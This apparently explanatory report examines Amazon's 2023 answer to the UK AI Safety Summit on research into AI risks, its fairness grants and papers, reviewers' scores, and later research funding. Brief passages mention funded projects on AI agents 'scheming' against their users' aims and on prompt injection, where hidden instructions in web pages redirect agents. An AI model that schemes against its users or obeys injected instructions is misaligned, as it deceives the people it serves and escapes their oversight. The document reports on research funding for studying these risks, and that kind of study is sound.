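# Amazon's 2023 statement to the UK AI Safety Summit on research into AI risks, and what followed

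## What was Amazon asked about research on AI risks in 2023?

On 27 October 2023 Amazon published written answers to the British government's questions about the safety of its artificial intelligence (the 2023 statement). The government had put the same questions to several leading AI developers ahead of the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting at Bletchley Park. Most of the questions concerned how a company tests, secures and monitors its models. In the question on research, the government asked what the company was doing, or helping others to do, to understand and reduce the risks of AI. Amazon's reply to that question (the research section) is one of nine in the statement and is headed "Research and Investment on Societal, Safety, and Security Risks".

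Outsiders can still check much of that reply because it names grant programmes and gives sums of money and the numbers of papers and partner universities. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, holds an unofficial plain-text copy of Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), with a warning that footnotes and tables may be missing. The UK Government's *Policy Updates* (2023), a page on the summit's website, linked to Amazon's own version, but the original does not turn up in a web search. AGORA dates the document to 1 October, probably as a placeholder for the month.

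### The summit and the request

The summit, held on 1 and 2 November 2023, brought together about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society to discuss frontier AI. The UK Government's introductory paper, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined this as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. It identified two dangers for the meeting to focus on: misuse, as when an AI model helps someone mount a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to keep in line with human values and intentions. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation mainly to other forums, on the grounds that international and domestic work on them was already under way.

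Michelle Donelan, then Britain's Technology Secretary, made the request to companies in September, according to the UK Government press release *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. It covered nine areas: rules for scaling up capability, testing (including "red teaming", in which people attack a model to expose its faults), sharing information about models, security, outsiders' reports of vulnerabilities, labels for AI-generated material, research on risks, monitoring of misuse, and control of training data. At least one company replied well before any answers were made public. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, noted in *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* that it had also given its answers in a letter dated 5 October.

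The press release refers to six companies, including Amazon, while the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) refers to seven. The seventh is Inflection, a late addition to the list, as Nate Soares noted in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that studies the dangers of AI smarter than people.) Participants at Bletchley discussed the policies and urged all frontier developers to keep expanding and publishing them.

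### The wording of the research question

The UK government began its question by remarking that AI capabilities are advancing rapidly and that much about their "societal, safety and security risks" is unknown. It then asked Amazon to describe "any efforts" to research such risks and to better understand and mitigate them, whether inside the company or with outside people, organisations or governments. The request also covered research that Amazon supported "through non-monetary means, such as compute or model access". Amazon reprinted each question above its answer.

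That last sentence covers help that only a few companies can give. Compute is the processing power that large AI experiments need in quantity. Model access lets outside researchers study a model that its developer otherwise keeps closed. An academic studying how a commercial system fails may need both, and Amazon is unusually well placed to supply them because it develops AI and runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses.

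The question about research was looser than others in the same document. The government asked for Amazon's policy documents on scaling and the conditions under which it would consider it unsafe to keep deploying a model. It also asked for response times on vulnerabilities and misuse, and how Amazon measured whether its monitoring for misuse worked. It asked for no comparable details about research, so Amazon could answer fully with a list of programmes, without giving its total spending or the number of people working on them, ranking the risks, or explaining what the findings had changed in its products.

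The question also doesn't use the phrase "frontier AI". Its three adjectives apply equally to a face-recognition system that makes more errors for some groups than for others and to a language model that could help with a weapon. So a company that replied with its work on bias was answering the government's question, even though the summit's organisers had left bias mostly to other forums.

### The government's yardstick

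On the day the answers came out, the UK government published a long guide to safety practices, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Officials meant it partly to show readers of the company policies what a good policy might look like. The guide covers the same nine areas as the request. The seventh is "Prioritising research on risks posed by AI", and Amazon's research section appeared under that heading on the summit website.

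The guide has four practices in this area: conduct research to advance AI safety, build tools that defend against harm, study social impacts with outside researchers, and share the results. Under the practice of conducting research, officials listed ten lines of work:

- **Interpretability and explainability:** understanding the inner workings of an AI system and explaining its behaviour.
- **Evaluation:** better ways to assess what a system can do, where its limits lie and which of its features bear on safety.
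- **Robustness:** resilience, for example against attacks that aim to stop a system working properly.
- **Reliability and controllability, or "alignment":** getting a system to keep to its specification and its designer's intentions, and to stop doing things that its user or developer does not want.
- **Bias and discrimination:** better ways to deal with unfair treatment of people by AI systems.
- **Privacy:** better ways to deal with the risks that AI systems create for people's privacy.
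- **Hallucinations:** reducing the tendency of language models to produce false information.
- **Cybersecurity:** keeping AI systems themselves secure.
- **Criminality:** preventing the use of AI for crimes such as fraud and online child sexual abuse.
- **Other societal harms:** preventing psychological harm, misinformation and the like.

A developer that finds its system will probably cause some serious harm should look for a defensive tool that could reduce the harm, and work on the tool with whoever will have to use it. One of the government's examples is software that helps social media companies spot AI-generated content. Officials wanted such tools ready by the time a system was released, and thought a developer might sometimes need to delay the release until they were.

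For research on social impacts, such as effects on employment or the spread of misinformation, the guide recommends that developers combine their data with that of third parties such as internet platforms, and offer researchers infrastructure and compute. It also warns against withholding access from researchers because of past or expected criticism. Officials encouraged developers to share results broadly, except where publication might cause harm.

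Amazon's answer can be judged against this list only to a limited extent. The guide and the answers appeared on the same day, so Amazon could not have based its answer on the published text, although the government had consulted companies while drafting it. Officials also left each organisation to judge which practices applied to it. The list does not rank its ten lines or set a minimum, so a company working on only two or three of them could fairly claim to do safety research. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, compared six companies' answers with the guide and judged that all six met the practice of conducting safety research. They suspected that the government had drafted this practice too broadly or vaguely.

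Soares objected instead to the phrase "identify and address" emerging risks, which he argued suggests that developers can watch their models for risky behaviour, fix what they find and carry on. He thought the whole present approach to AI would likely prove unsafe as systems approached superintelligence. He would have preferred the government to ask for technical alignment research to be prioritised, because that wording leaves more room for finding that an entire line of development has to be abandoned.

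With those reservations, the ten lines are a fair checklist. They make it easy to see which risks an answer leaves out, but they are a poor test of whether a company researches AI risks at all, since nearly any company would pass.

### The White House commitment behind the heading

In its guide, the government traced six of the nine areas, including research, to promises that leading companies had made in July 2023. On 21 July, President Joe Biden brought seven of those companies, including Amazon, to the White House to announce a set of voluntary commitments (White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

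The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. The seventh begins "Prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems" and names two subjects, avoiding harmful bias and discrimination and protecting privacy. A short explanation starts with the importance of keeping AI systems from spreading bias or discriminating. It mentions safety research only afterward, as one item in a list of general undertakings to empower trust and safety teams, advance AI safety research and privacy, protect children, and manage risks proactively.

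The companies made a firmer promise about research under the first commitment, which is mainly about red teaming. They also undertook there to advance research on the interpretability of AI systems' decisions and on making systems more robust against misuse. Amazon's own announcement omitted this promise because it reproduced the headline of each commitment, including the seventh, without the explanatory paragraphs. But Amazon had still agreed to it, so any assessment of the company's research against its July commitments should cover interpretability and robustness as well as bias and privacy.

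Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier of mid-2023. The White House's examples of that frontier included Amazon's Titan models and OpenAI's GPT-4. The research commitment refers to AI systems in general, so this limit does not seem to apply to it. The companies intended all eight commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

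By October, Amazon faced two official views of what research on AI risk was for. The White House had put bias and privacy first. The British organisers had called their summit to discuss misuse and loss of control, though their guide covered both sets of concerns. A reply about fairness would fit the July commitment well and cover at least one of the ten British lines, but it would barely address misuse or loss of control.

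### The standing of Amazon's answer

Amazon's 2023 statement responds to a request and is not binding. The UK Government described the practices in its guide as a point of reference and cautioned against reading them as policy "that must be enacted". The AGORA archive labels the statement "enacted", but this means only that a private company has adopted it. In the research section, Amazon gave sums for particular programmes but no overall budget for work on AI risks and no staffing target. Most of the section describes activity already under way. The few sentences about the future cover such things as a conference on fairness that Amazon planned to host in January 2024.

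The word "prioritise" appears in the British government's heading and in the White House text. Amazon used neither that word nor any equivalent in its research section, so it did not promise in this document to prioritise research on AI risks. It called itself "committed to responsible AI research" and its approach "proactive". (Responsible AI is Amazon's umbrella term for work on fairness, privacy, safety, security and related qualities.) Amazon had adopted the stronger word in July, when it listed the White House commitments on its website and supported them. A charge that Amazon failed to prioritise research on AI risks therefore has to rest on the July commitment. Even then it would be hard to prove, because the White House neither defined the term nor said what the research should take priority over.

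The UK Government expected publicity to achieve some of what the law did not, writing that publication would "help drive transparency" about how companies were putting their commitments into practice. It also recorded the view of several participants at Bletchley that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing. Matthew Gray, who read the company policies closely for MIRI, doubted that such documents gave a reader much to evaluate, unless a company disputed the questions or answered one of them badly. He thought that judging the companies properly would probably also require looking at their track records and other statements.

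## What research did Amazon say it did and funded?

Amazon answered the government's question about research with a list of grant programmes, papers, courses, memberships and products. All of them relate to responsible AI in some way, but only some are research into risks.

### The programmes and the money

The largest research item is the Fairness in AI grant programme, which Amazon has funded since 2019 with the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that pays for much of the country's basic research. Amazon described it as a three-year, $20 million collaboration that had so far supported 70 academics at over 40 institutions and led to 283 publications. The $20 million includes the NSF's contribution, and Amazon didn't give its own share.

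Two smaller schemes are Amazon's alone. Amazon Research Awards give academics and non-profit organisations unrestricted money and cloud credits (prepaid use of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business), and they included a fairness track of about $1 million. Amazon did not say whether the $1 million was a yearly sum or a total, or how much of it came as credits. The company also makes a yearly grant for cybersecurity research, including the security of generative AI, but did not give the amount.

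Amazon also had university hubs, which are standing partnerships with Columbia, UCLA, the University of Washington, MIT, the University of Texas at Austin and Max Planck in Germany. Since the first began in 2021, the hubs had funded more than 120 research projects and 65 PhD fellowships. Amazon credited them with spreading responsible AI research, but gave neither their budget nor the number of projects that deal with risks, so the 120 can't all be assumed to be safety research. Amazon also had posts for visiting academics, part-time scholars and postdoctoral scientists. It said these let academics pursue responsible AI research while keeping their university roles, but didn't say how many do.

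The remaining items are education, products and memberships. The biggest is the AWS AI & ML Scholarship, a $10 million-a-year programme that prepares students from under-represented groups for careers in machine learning. By October 2023 it had awarded $15 million to 3,000 students, and Amazon expected to give another 1,000 students $5 million that year. That would bring the total to $20 million, the same as the whole fairness programme, including the NSF's share. Training more people from a wider range of backgrounds may well improve the field, but it doesn't show how AI systems fail. Amazon also offers free courses through its Machine Learning University.

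The products are SageMaker Clarify, which helps developers find bias in their models, and Augmented AI, which brings human reviewers into automated decisions. The memberships include working groups of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies together with civil society groups. Amazon also helps American, European and international bodies write technical standards on subjects such as data quality, bias and transparency. These standards can reduce harm, but they mostly apply research that others have to do first.

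The government had asked specifically about help in kind, such as compute or access to models. Amazon's cloud credits were help with compute, but in the research section Amazon mentioned no scheme for letting outside researchers study its own models. At the time, its main language model, Titan Text, was open only to selected customers in a limited preview.

Besides the fairness conference planned for January 2024, Amazon's only promise with a date was to award the extra scholarships during 2023, and that promise was unrelated to research.

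### The five papers

Amazon also summarised five recent papers by its researchers, some written with university colleagues. Four are about bias and one is about privacy.

Only one of the five papers is about language models, the technology that had prompted the summit. In *I'm fully who I am*, Ovalle, Jaggers and colleagues (2023) measured how often these models misgender people by referring to them with the wrong pronoun. They built a collection of prompts called TANGO from sentences on the Nonbinary Wiki, a community website. One prompt is "Casey is an American actor and they are known for their roles in film". A language model continues the text, and a simple program compares the pronoun in the prompt with the first pronoun in the continuation. If the model writes "He grew up in Ohio" instead of "They grew up in Ohio", the program records a case of misgendering.

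The researchers then varied the pronoun, using he, she, they and three newer pronouns (xe, ey and fae). They also replaced Casey with typically male or female names or with a description such as "the cellist in my orchestra". This produced 2,880 prompts. Relying on the first pronoun is crude, since it may refer to someone else the model has introduced. When the researchers compared the program's results with human ratings of 1,200 texts, the correlation was moderate for two models (about 0.55) and strong for a third (0.84).

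GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, kept using the right pronoun in 82% of texts when that pronoun was "he" or "she", 46% when it was "they", and 10% when it was one of the newer pronouns. The figures for ChatGPT were 96%, 95% and 74%. A second, far larger set of prompts stated a person's gender identity, and the continuations were most toxic on average when the person was transgender or non-binary. The paper covered four models, and none of them were Amazon's.

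The second paper, *Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Bias Benchmarking in Face Recognition*, by Chouldechova, Deng and colleagues, presents a way to estimate a face-verification system's error rates without knowing who is in the photographs. Such a system gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score passes a threshold. To count its errors, a tester normally has to know who is in every photograph, and few organisations do. The paper's method, SPE-FR, relies on the fact that pairs showing the same person tend to score higher than pairs showing different people. It fits two overlapping curves to the scores, one for each kind of pair, and estimates what share of the pairs belongs to each. The part of the "same person" curve below the threshold gives the rate of missed matches, and the part of the "different people" curve above it gives the rate of false matches.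 Repeating this for each ethnic group or sex shows whether the system works worse for some of them.

To test the method, the researchers trained systems they expected to be biased, for example by leaving all African faces out of the training data. SPE-FR estimated the error rates accurately and exposed the bias on one public collection of photographs. On another, it overestimated missed matches and underestimated false matches, but it still got the differences between groups right. It is therefore better suited to detecting unequal treatment than to certifying a system's accuracy. It also still needs a label, or a guess, for the group each face belongs to.

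In *Utility-Preserving Privacy-Enabled Speech Embeddings for Emotion Detection*, Lavania, Das and colleagues (2023) sought to make software that could recognise the emotion in a voice but not the speaker. Such software first turns a recording into an embedding, here a list of 512 numbers. An established approach rewards the system during training for detecting emotion and penalises it for identifying the speaker. When the researchers trained a new model on the resulting embeddings, it still identified the right speaker 61% of the time on one set of recordings and 80% on another, although the approach had seemed to work. Systems trained to identify speakers scored 68% and 98% on the same sets.

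To fix this, they rank the 512 numbers by how much each one helps with either task. They keep the few that matter most for emotion, except any that also give away the speaker, and shuffle the rest between recordings. On the first set, speaker identification fell to less than a tenth of its original level with little loss in detecting emotion. On the second, the score for identifying speakers fell by at most 63%. The shuffling protected speakers better on both sets when the original training had ignored speaker identity, because the penalty itself let information about the speakers leak in. Amazon's summary, however, describes the method as a modification of embeddings trained with the penalty.

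*Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues, 2023) presents a fairer version of principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique for compressing data with many columns into a few while keeping as much of the variation as possible. Data compressed with ordinary PCA can still reveal a person's sex or race. The fair version finds the direction in which the averages of two groups differ, removes it, and runs ordinary PCA on what is left. The groups then have the same average, and no linear formula applied to the compressed data correlates with group membership. The method took less than half a second on data with 800 columns, while one earlier method needed over 2,000 seconds on data with 100 columns.

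The main advance was speed, and the protection has limits. On a well-known income dataset compressed to ten columns, the researchers measured the gap between two groups in how often a classifier made positive predictions. The gap fell from 18 percentage points to 4 with a linear classifier, but stayed at 16 with a more flexible one, which could pick up differences other than the averages. A variant that also evens out the spread of the two groups reduced the gap to 9 points, but accuracy dropped from about 94% to 87%.

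In *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (2021), Diana, Gill and colleagues asked how a company can make a model fair by race when it has no data about race. American lenders face this problem because the law forbids them to use race as an input to consumer lending models. The usual workaround is to guess race from surnames and addresses, but earlier research had found that even guesses tuned for accuracy can lead to badly wrong estimates of how biased a model is.

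In the paper's scheme, someone who has the race data trains a proxy, which gives each person a score for each group, and passes it to the lender. The proxy has to reproduce each group's error rate, but it doesn't have to identify anyone's race correctly. Suppose a lending model misjudges 30 of the 200 members of a group, or 15%. The group's proxy scores for everyone the model misjudges, divided by the total of its scores for all people, should also come to about 15%. This has to hold for every model the lender might choose from an agreed class. If the proxy's estimates are never off by more than one percentage point, a model whose error rates look equal across groups by the proxy can have true rates that differ by at most two points. The researchers found this much easier than predicting race accurately, and possible even where race is hard to predict. Their guarantee assumes that a good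 proxy exists among the candidates, which they acknowledged is difficult to verify in advance.

The five papers are serious technical work, and anyone can read them. But Amazon didn't connect any of them to a product it sells, so the research section doesn't show whether Amazon's face recognition or lending customers ever benefited from them.

### What the research section leaves out

Amazon's answer was narrow compared with the ten lines of research in the UK Government's guide. The table compares those ten lines with the research section of Amazon's 2023 statement and with the rest of the statement, where Amazon described how it tests and protects its own products.

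| Line of research | In the research section | Elsewhere in the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and explainability | Nothing | Tests of Titan for explainability |
| Evaluation | New ways to measure bias | Tests of Titan's overall risk |
| Robustness | Nothing | Tests for robustness |
| Controllability and alignment | Nothing | Tests for both, and training on human feedback |
| Bias and discrimination | Fairness grants, four papers, Clarify | Bias tests of Titan |
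| Privacy | The paper on speech | Rules on customers' data |
| Hallucinations | Nothing | Tests for "veracity" |
| Cybersecurity | A yearly grant | Red teams and penetration tests |
| Criminality | Nothing | Usage rules and automated detection of abuse |
| Other societal harms | TANGO, in part | Rules against disinformation, exploration of watermarks |

The section covers bias far more than any other subject, with a little on privacy and security. It includes no research on interpretability or alignment, although the speech paper uses a tool for explaining models to rank its 512 numbers. It also includes no research on evaluating dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon.

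The closest Amazon came to describing research on AI risks was in its answer on scaling. It said it assesses whether a Titan model makes a malicious person more likely to cause harm, or makes the harm more severe, than internet access alone would. Amazon concluded that the models posed no added safety risk by that standard, but it didn't name the tests or give scores. This is product testing, and other researchers can't build on it without published methods or results.

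In the same answer, Amazon listed three things that it and "the broader scientific community" would need to work on: a shared definition of a capability, a better understanding of how capabilities relate to risk, and methods of "provably enforcing constraints" on what an AI does with its capabilities. The third comes close to the summit's concern about loss of control. Amazon named no projects on any of the three in its research section.

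### The case for Amazon's emphasis

Amazon had good reasons to lead with fairness. The fairness grants and the five papers closely match its July commitment to research on bias and privacy, and the British question also covered societal risks. Bias is already a danger in the kinds of system these papers study, and researchers can measure it. If Amazon was right that Titan added no danger beyond what the internet already posed, it also had less reason than a developer of stronger models to study catastrophic misuse.

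These reasons explain what Amazon included better than what it left out. The July commitments also covered research on interpretability and robustness. The first item on the list Amazon published on its website is red teaming for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns, such as biology and cyber. Amazon's Bedrock service sold access to models from Anthropic, Meta and others as well as to Titan. Amazon could have funded outside research on severe risks without building the most capable models itself.

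### What reviewers made of the answer in 2023

Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence published a rapid review in which 15 researchers scored six companies' answers against the government's 42 recommended practices. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues gave two points for each practice a company met, one for a doubtful case and none for one it didn't meet. At least two people checked every score. Amazon got 58%, the second-lowest result, ahead of Meta at 48%. Anthropic got 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft each got 75%, and OpenAI got 74%.

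The reviewers called Amazon's response short and less detailed than the others, but praised its account of physical security at data centres. They took points off for its answer on sharing information, partly because it didn't mention model cards, which are short public documents on a model's uses and limits. That seems harsh, because Amazon described its similar "AI Service Cards" in the same answer and said it was preparing one for Titan.

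Amazon's 58% score is a poor guide to its research, because only four of the 42 practices concern research, and they account for just 8 of the 84 available points. The published article doesn't give Amazon a separate research score, and the marks for individual practices are in a linked spreadsheet. All six companies met the practice of conducting safety research, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The reviewers singled out OpenAI's safety research and Meta's answer on research for praise, but not Amazon's. Meta still came last overall, so a company's rank is evidently a weak indicator of how it did on research.

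MIRI's two readers also disagreed about how far Amazon's policy fell short of Microsoft's. Nate Soares, who had only skimmed the policies, thought it was far worse, while Matthew Gray, who had read them more closely, thought it was only modestly worse. Both ranked it well above Meta's, though Soares would have failed all the companies. Gray described Amazon as an experienced technology company that takes security seriously and wants to sell products to its customers.

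These rankings cover whole policies, but Gray called OpenAI's answer to the research question "the real deal", because OpenAI admitted that current alignment methods rely on human supervision and won't work on systems much smarter than people. Amazon's research section has no comparable passage. Soares, who had wanted the government to ask for alignment research, doubted that companies or regulators could tell whether such research was making progress.

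## What became of the university funding Amazon named?

The Fairness in AI programme, the largest research item in Amazon's 2023 statement, had chosen its last projects by 2022. Amazon Research Awards and at least some of the university hubs have continued. But the awards now rarely fund work on fairness, and regularly fund projects on the safety and security of AI agents (systems that act for a user, for example by operating websites).

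### The Fairness in AI programme

When NSF and Amazon launched the programme in 2019, some researchers welcomed it. Others saw a conflict of interest for academics who would be scrutinising AI at Amazon and its competitors, according to The Star's *Amazon's role in co-sponsoring research on fairness in AI draws mixed reaction* (2019).

The programme's rules dealt with part of that worry. Under the third call for proposals (NSF, 2021), Amazon had no role in reviewing proposals or choosing winners. It could not observe the review or see the proposals, and NSF gave it only summary figures, such as the number of submissions. Amazon's researchers could advise a project if the academics asked, but could not direct it. Winners had to publish their results promptly.

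Amazon still benefited from the funding. Winners had to license their inventions to both funders for free and release their code on terms that let companies use it in closed-source products. Amazon could also ask for progress reports, calls and site visits. Although Amazon was kept out of the review, a researcher hoping for another Amazon grant might still hesitate to criticise the company.

The programme awarded 34 grants in three rounds. The first two rounds produced 21 grants. Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021) reported that the second, in early 2021, included work on hiring, medicine, education and criminal justice. Amazon and NSF announced the other 13 grants, worth up to $9.5 million, in 2022.

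The award lists don't make clear how much of this Amazon paid. The 2021 call required budgets of $600,000 to $1 million per project, but Amazon's announcement lists only about $393,000 each for several of them. That is probably NSF's share alone, because NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* says that NSF's listings leave out Amazon's contribution. If so, Amazon paid at least a third of those projects' cost.

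The 2021 call closed on 3 August that year, and no later call could be found. NSF (2022) referred to "all three years of the program" when it announced the 13 awards, and it now lists the programme as archived. So the two funders had apparently committed all the money before Amazon described the programme to the British government. Much of the research was probably still under way then, since projects from the last round could run for up to three years.

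### What the grants paid for

The 2022 projects were more varied than the five papers in Amazon's statement. A Harvard team proposed to study fairness in decisions about where to resettle refugees. Researchers at Bowling Green State University planned to generate explanations of the scores that American juvenile courts use to predict reoffending, and to test whether young people and officials understood the explanations. A Duke team worked on methods that let doctors see how an AI system reached its advice on patients at risk of seizures. The last two projects are about explainability, a subject missing from the research section of Amazon's statement. But they concern fairly simple models for particular decisions, not the inner workings of large language models.

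One project, at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, concerned speech recognition, which Amazon uses in its voice assistant Alexa. Speech recognition often works less well for people with regional or foreign accents or with disabilities. The team planned tests to measure how useful a recogniser is to each group, and others to find which sounds cause errors. It also planned training methods meant to guarantee equal performance for every group in the data.

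Another project, BRIMI (Bias Reduction In Medical Information), set out to detect biased or false health information that disproportionately harms minority groups. Its partners included Seattle Children's Hospital, according to the University of Connecticut's *Announcing BRIMI* (2022). The project's leader, Dori-Hacohen, has since reported on software that looks for bias in medical teaching material (*Reducing Biases towards Minoritized Populations in Medical Curricular Content via AI*). The best version scored 0.923 on a standard measure, 27.8% better than the baseline. At that score, it would rank a biased example above an unbiased one about 92% of the time. A model trained to spot several kinds of bias at once did no better than separate models for each kind. The work closely matches BRIMI's subject, but it is unclear whether the grant paid for it.

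### The conference and the 2025 cuts

A web search finds no record that the fairness conference planned for January 2024 took place. That is weak evidence that Amazon broke its promise, because the event may have been a small meeting of grant holders, which could easily leave no public record. NSF's call had provided for up to two such meetings a year, one of them probably in Seattle, where Amazon is based.

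In April 2025 NSF abruptly cancelled hundreds of grants (more than 380, according to O'Brien of the Associated Press) to comply with President Donald Trump's directives against research on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. One cancelled project was a computer scientist's study of how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information. This sounds very much like BRIMI, which dealt with both minority groups and false information, but O'Brien named neither the project nor the researcher.

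The *NSF Summary* from Grant Witness, a project that tracks cancelled grants, counts 85 terminations in NSF's computing directorate and 266 in its social science directorate. Those two directorates ran the fairness programme with Amazon, but the totals don't show whether any of the programme's 34 grants were terminated. Any damage to the programme was probably limited, because most of its projects would have been finished or nearly finished by April 2025. An NSF cancellation also would not automatically have stopped Amazon's payments, since each funder managed its own agreement.

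### Amazon Research Awards since 2023

Amazon Research Awards are much smaller than the fairness grants. A typical award in fall 2025 was $70,000 to $80,000 in cash, according to the University of Central Florida's notice to staff, *Call for proposals* (2025). A project in the last round of the fairness programme cost roughly ten times that. The awards also included cloud credits, capped at between $40,000 and $250,000 depending on the subject. However, Amazon claims no rights over the results of these awards.

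The latest calls found for the fairness track named in Amazon's statement are from 2022. Amazon's *Alexa* (2022) asked for research that used explainability to make AI fairer, and the University of Cambridge's *Amazon Research Awards issues winter 2022 call for proposals* (2022) lists similar topics. Amazon may have run the track again later, either as one of the six areas in which it was accepting proposals when the statement came out (Amazon, 2023) or as one of two others mentioned in UBC's *Amazon Research Awards spring 2024 call for proposals* (2024).

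None of the rounds since fall 2024 has had a separate fairness track:

| Round | Subjects of the calls | Recipients announced |
|---|---|---|
| Fall 2024 | Information security, automated reasoning, general AI, cryptography, sustainability | 75 |
| Spring 2025 | Information security, advertising, AI agents, Trainium chips, "Think Big" | 63 |
| Fall 2025 | Information security, AI agents, automated reasoning, cryptography, cybercrime and abuse, sustainability, "Think Big", responsible AI on Trainium chips | 102, in two announcements |
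| Spring 2026 | Information security, AI agents, "Amazon 2030", Amazon security, robotics, Trainium chips | Call closed 6 May 2026 |

The University at Albany's *Amazon Science* lists the spring 2026 subjects. In spring 2025, the general description of the awards still named fairness among the areas Amazon funds, according to Boston University's *Funding Opportunity* (2025).

The closest successor to the fairness track is Amazon's fall 2025 call on responsible AI, *Build on Trainium* (2025). (Trainium is Amazon's own chip for training AI models.) The call had five priority topics, beginning with "AI safety and alignment". Under that heading, Amazon asked for work on robustness, on getting AI systems to follow human intentions, on keeping people in control of systems as they become more capable, and, fourth and last, on fairness, privacy and bias. Amazon was offering to fund a wider range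 of work than it had described in the 2023 research section.

Amazon also had a commercial reason for the call. The call offered cloud credits and training but no cash, and one of its criteria was whether applicants planned to use Amazon's hardware. The wider programme, worth $110 million in credits, is meant to get academics to adopt Amazon's Trainium chip and write open-source software for it. Safety researchers get computing power they might not otherwise be able to afford, but they can't use the credits to pay a student, and they may have to adapt their code to an unfamiliar chip.

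The 2023 statement also named a yearly Amazon grant for cybersecurity research, which is easier to trace. Information security appears in every round in the table, and an Amazon manager quoted in the main fall 2025 announcement said the team had funded such research since 2020. In its Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework report on the OECD's website, Amazon also said it was continuing to invest in academic security research.

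These grants have moved closer to AI risk. In fall 2024, most of the five recipients in this track were using AI to defend computer systems (Amazon). A year later, three of the five were working on the security of AI agents themselves. One of their projects deals with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read.

### How many of the projects concern AI risk?

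The main fall 2025 announcement (Amazon) lists 68 recipients and the titles of their 64 projects, some of which are shared. A project counts here as research on AI risk if its title names a way AI systems can fail or do harm, or a defence against one. Projects that use AI to fight other dangers don't count, nor do those on general cryptography or on making AI more capable.

By this rule, six of the 64 projects count, or about 9%. One, at the University of Michigan, concerns "scheming", in which AI agents secretly pursue aims their users don't want. Another, at MIT, applies cryptography to AI safety. The others cover prompt injection, the security of AI agents, red teaming of agents that use the web, and watermarks for AI-written text. The total would be ten if it included the projects on private data in AI systems and on removing learned information from models.

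The rule may be too strict about automated reasoning, which uses mathematical proof to check that software behaves as intended. This was the largest group in the announcement, with 22 recipients, and research on the provable constraints on AI that Amazon had called for in 2023 would most likely be in this group. But most of the 22 titles are about ordinary programs or better proof tools, and none is plainly about limiting what an AI system can do.

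Amazon announced the 34 recipients of the responsible AI call separately. At least 13 of their 32 projects concern AI risk. One of these is a set of safety tests for agents that use software tools, and another is a study of whether larger language models bring larger risks. Several of the remaining projects are about making models cheaper to run or better at languages with little training data. Across both announcements, at least 19 of 96 projects, or about a fifth, concern AI risk.

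Only one of the 96 titles mentions bias, that of a University of California San Diego project on social bias in AI-generated images. Amazon could reply, with some justification, that fairness research has moved to other tracks. For example, a project on medical conversations in Indian languages may well reduce unequal treatment without being called fairness research. The argument is much stronger for safety research, because in spring 2025 Amazon funded projects on measuring the harm done by AI agents, on alignment among several agents, and on limiting harm from agents that operate computers, all in a track called "Agentic AI".

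Titles are only a rough guide to a project's subject, however. The announcements also don't include how much each project received, so a fifth of the projects may have received more or less than a fifth of the money. Amazon doesn't list the proposals it rejected either, so outsiders can't tell whether the company lost interest in fairness or researchers stopped applying to work on it.

### The university hubs

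At least two of the six hubs were active after the 2023 statement. UCLA's hub announced eight new awards in January 2025 for research on AI's effects on society. It has the clearest focus on responsible AI of the six, with a stated interest in bias, fairness and accountability (UCLA Samueli's *UCLA and Amazon Announce 2024 Science Hub Awards* (2025)). The University of Washington's hub was still advertising Amazon's grants to university staff in spring 2026 (UW+Amazon Science Hub website (2026)).

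The hub at the University of Texas named 15 PhD students as Amazon fellows in an undated notice, *Amazon Awards 15 UT Graduate Students AI Ph.D. Fellowships*. They include one student working on the efficiency of language models and another on how robots learn, subjects that have little to do with AI risk. It is unclear whether the hubs at Columbia, MIT and Max Planck are still running.

In July 2023, in its last round before the statement, Columbia made four awards, according to Columbia Engineering's *Columbia Center of AI Technology Announces Four New Faculty Research Awards* (2023). One was for algorithmic fairness and another for a market in which people could trade data without giving up their privacy. The other two were for interpreting artistic images and for studying how people interact with computers. So one of the four awards concerned AI risk, or two if the privacy project counts.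 Four awards are far too few to estimate the share across all the hubs, but they confirm that hub money also pays for other kinds of research.

Amazon also funds university programmes outside the six hubs. One is the ASSET Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which specialises in safe, explainable and trustworthy AI. Amazon's cloud business is giving 12 PhD students there $840,000 in 2026, or $70,000 each. The previous year's fellows worked on subjects including interpretability and AI safety, so this money is more clearly tied to AI risk than most of what the hubs have announced. Amazon's partnership with Virginia Tech is also paying for new research projects from autumn 2026.

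## What research on AI safety has Amazon produced or paid for since?

Since 2023 Amazon has started research on severe risks, which the research section of its statement to the British government did not cover. The most substantial work is a series of tests of whether its Nova language models, the successors to Titan, could help someone build a weapon or attack computer systems. Amazon has also given outside researchers cloud credits, prize money and access to a model it built for them.

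### Credits for government institutes

In early 2024 Amazon joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body announced during the Bletchley summit. Amazon promised the institute $5 million in compute credits to develop tools for organisations to test the safety of their models. It was especially interested in tests for very large models and for particular kinds of danger. The announcement gave no timetable and named no projects, and it does not show that Amazon delivered the credits. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) still lists the consortium among the bodies the company works with.

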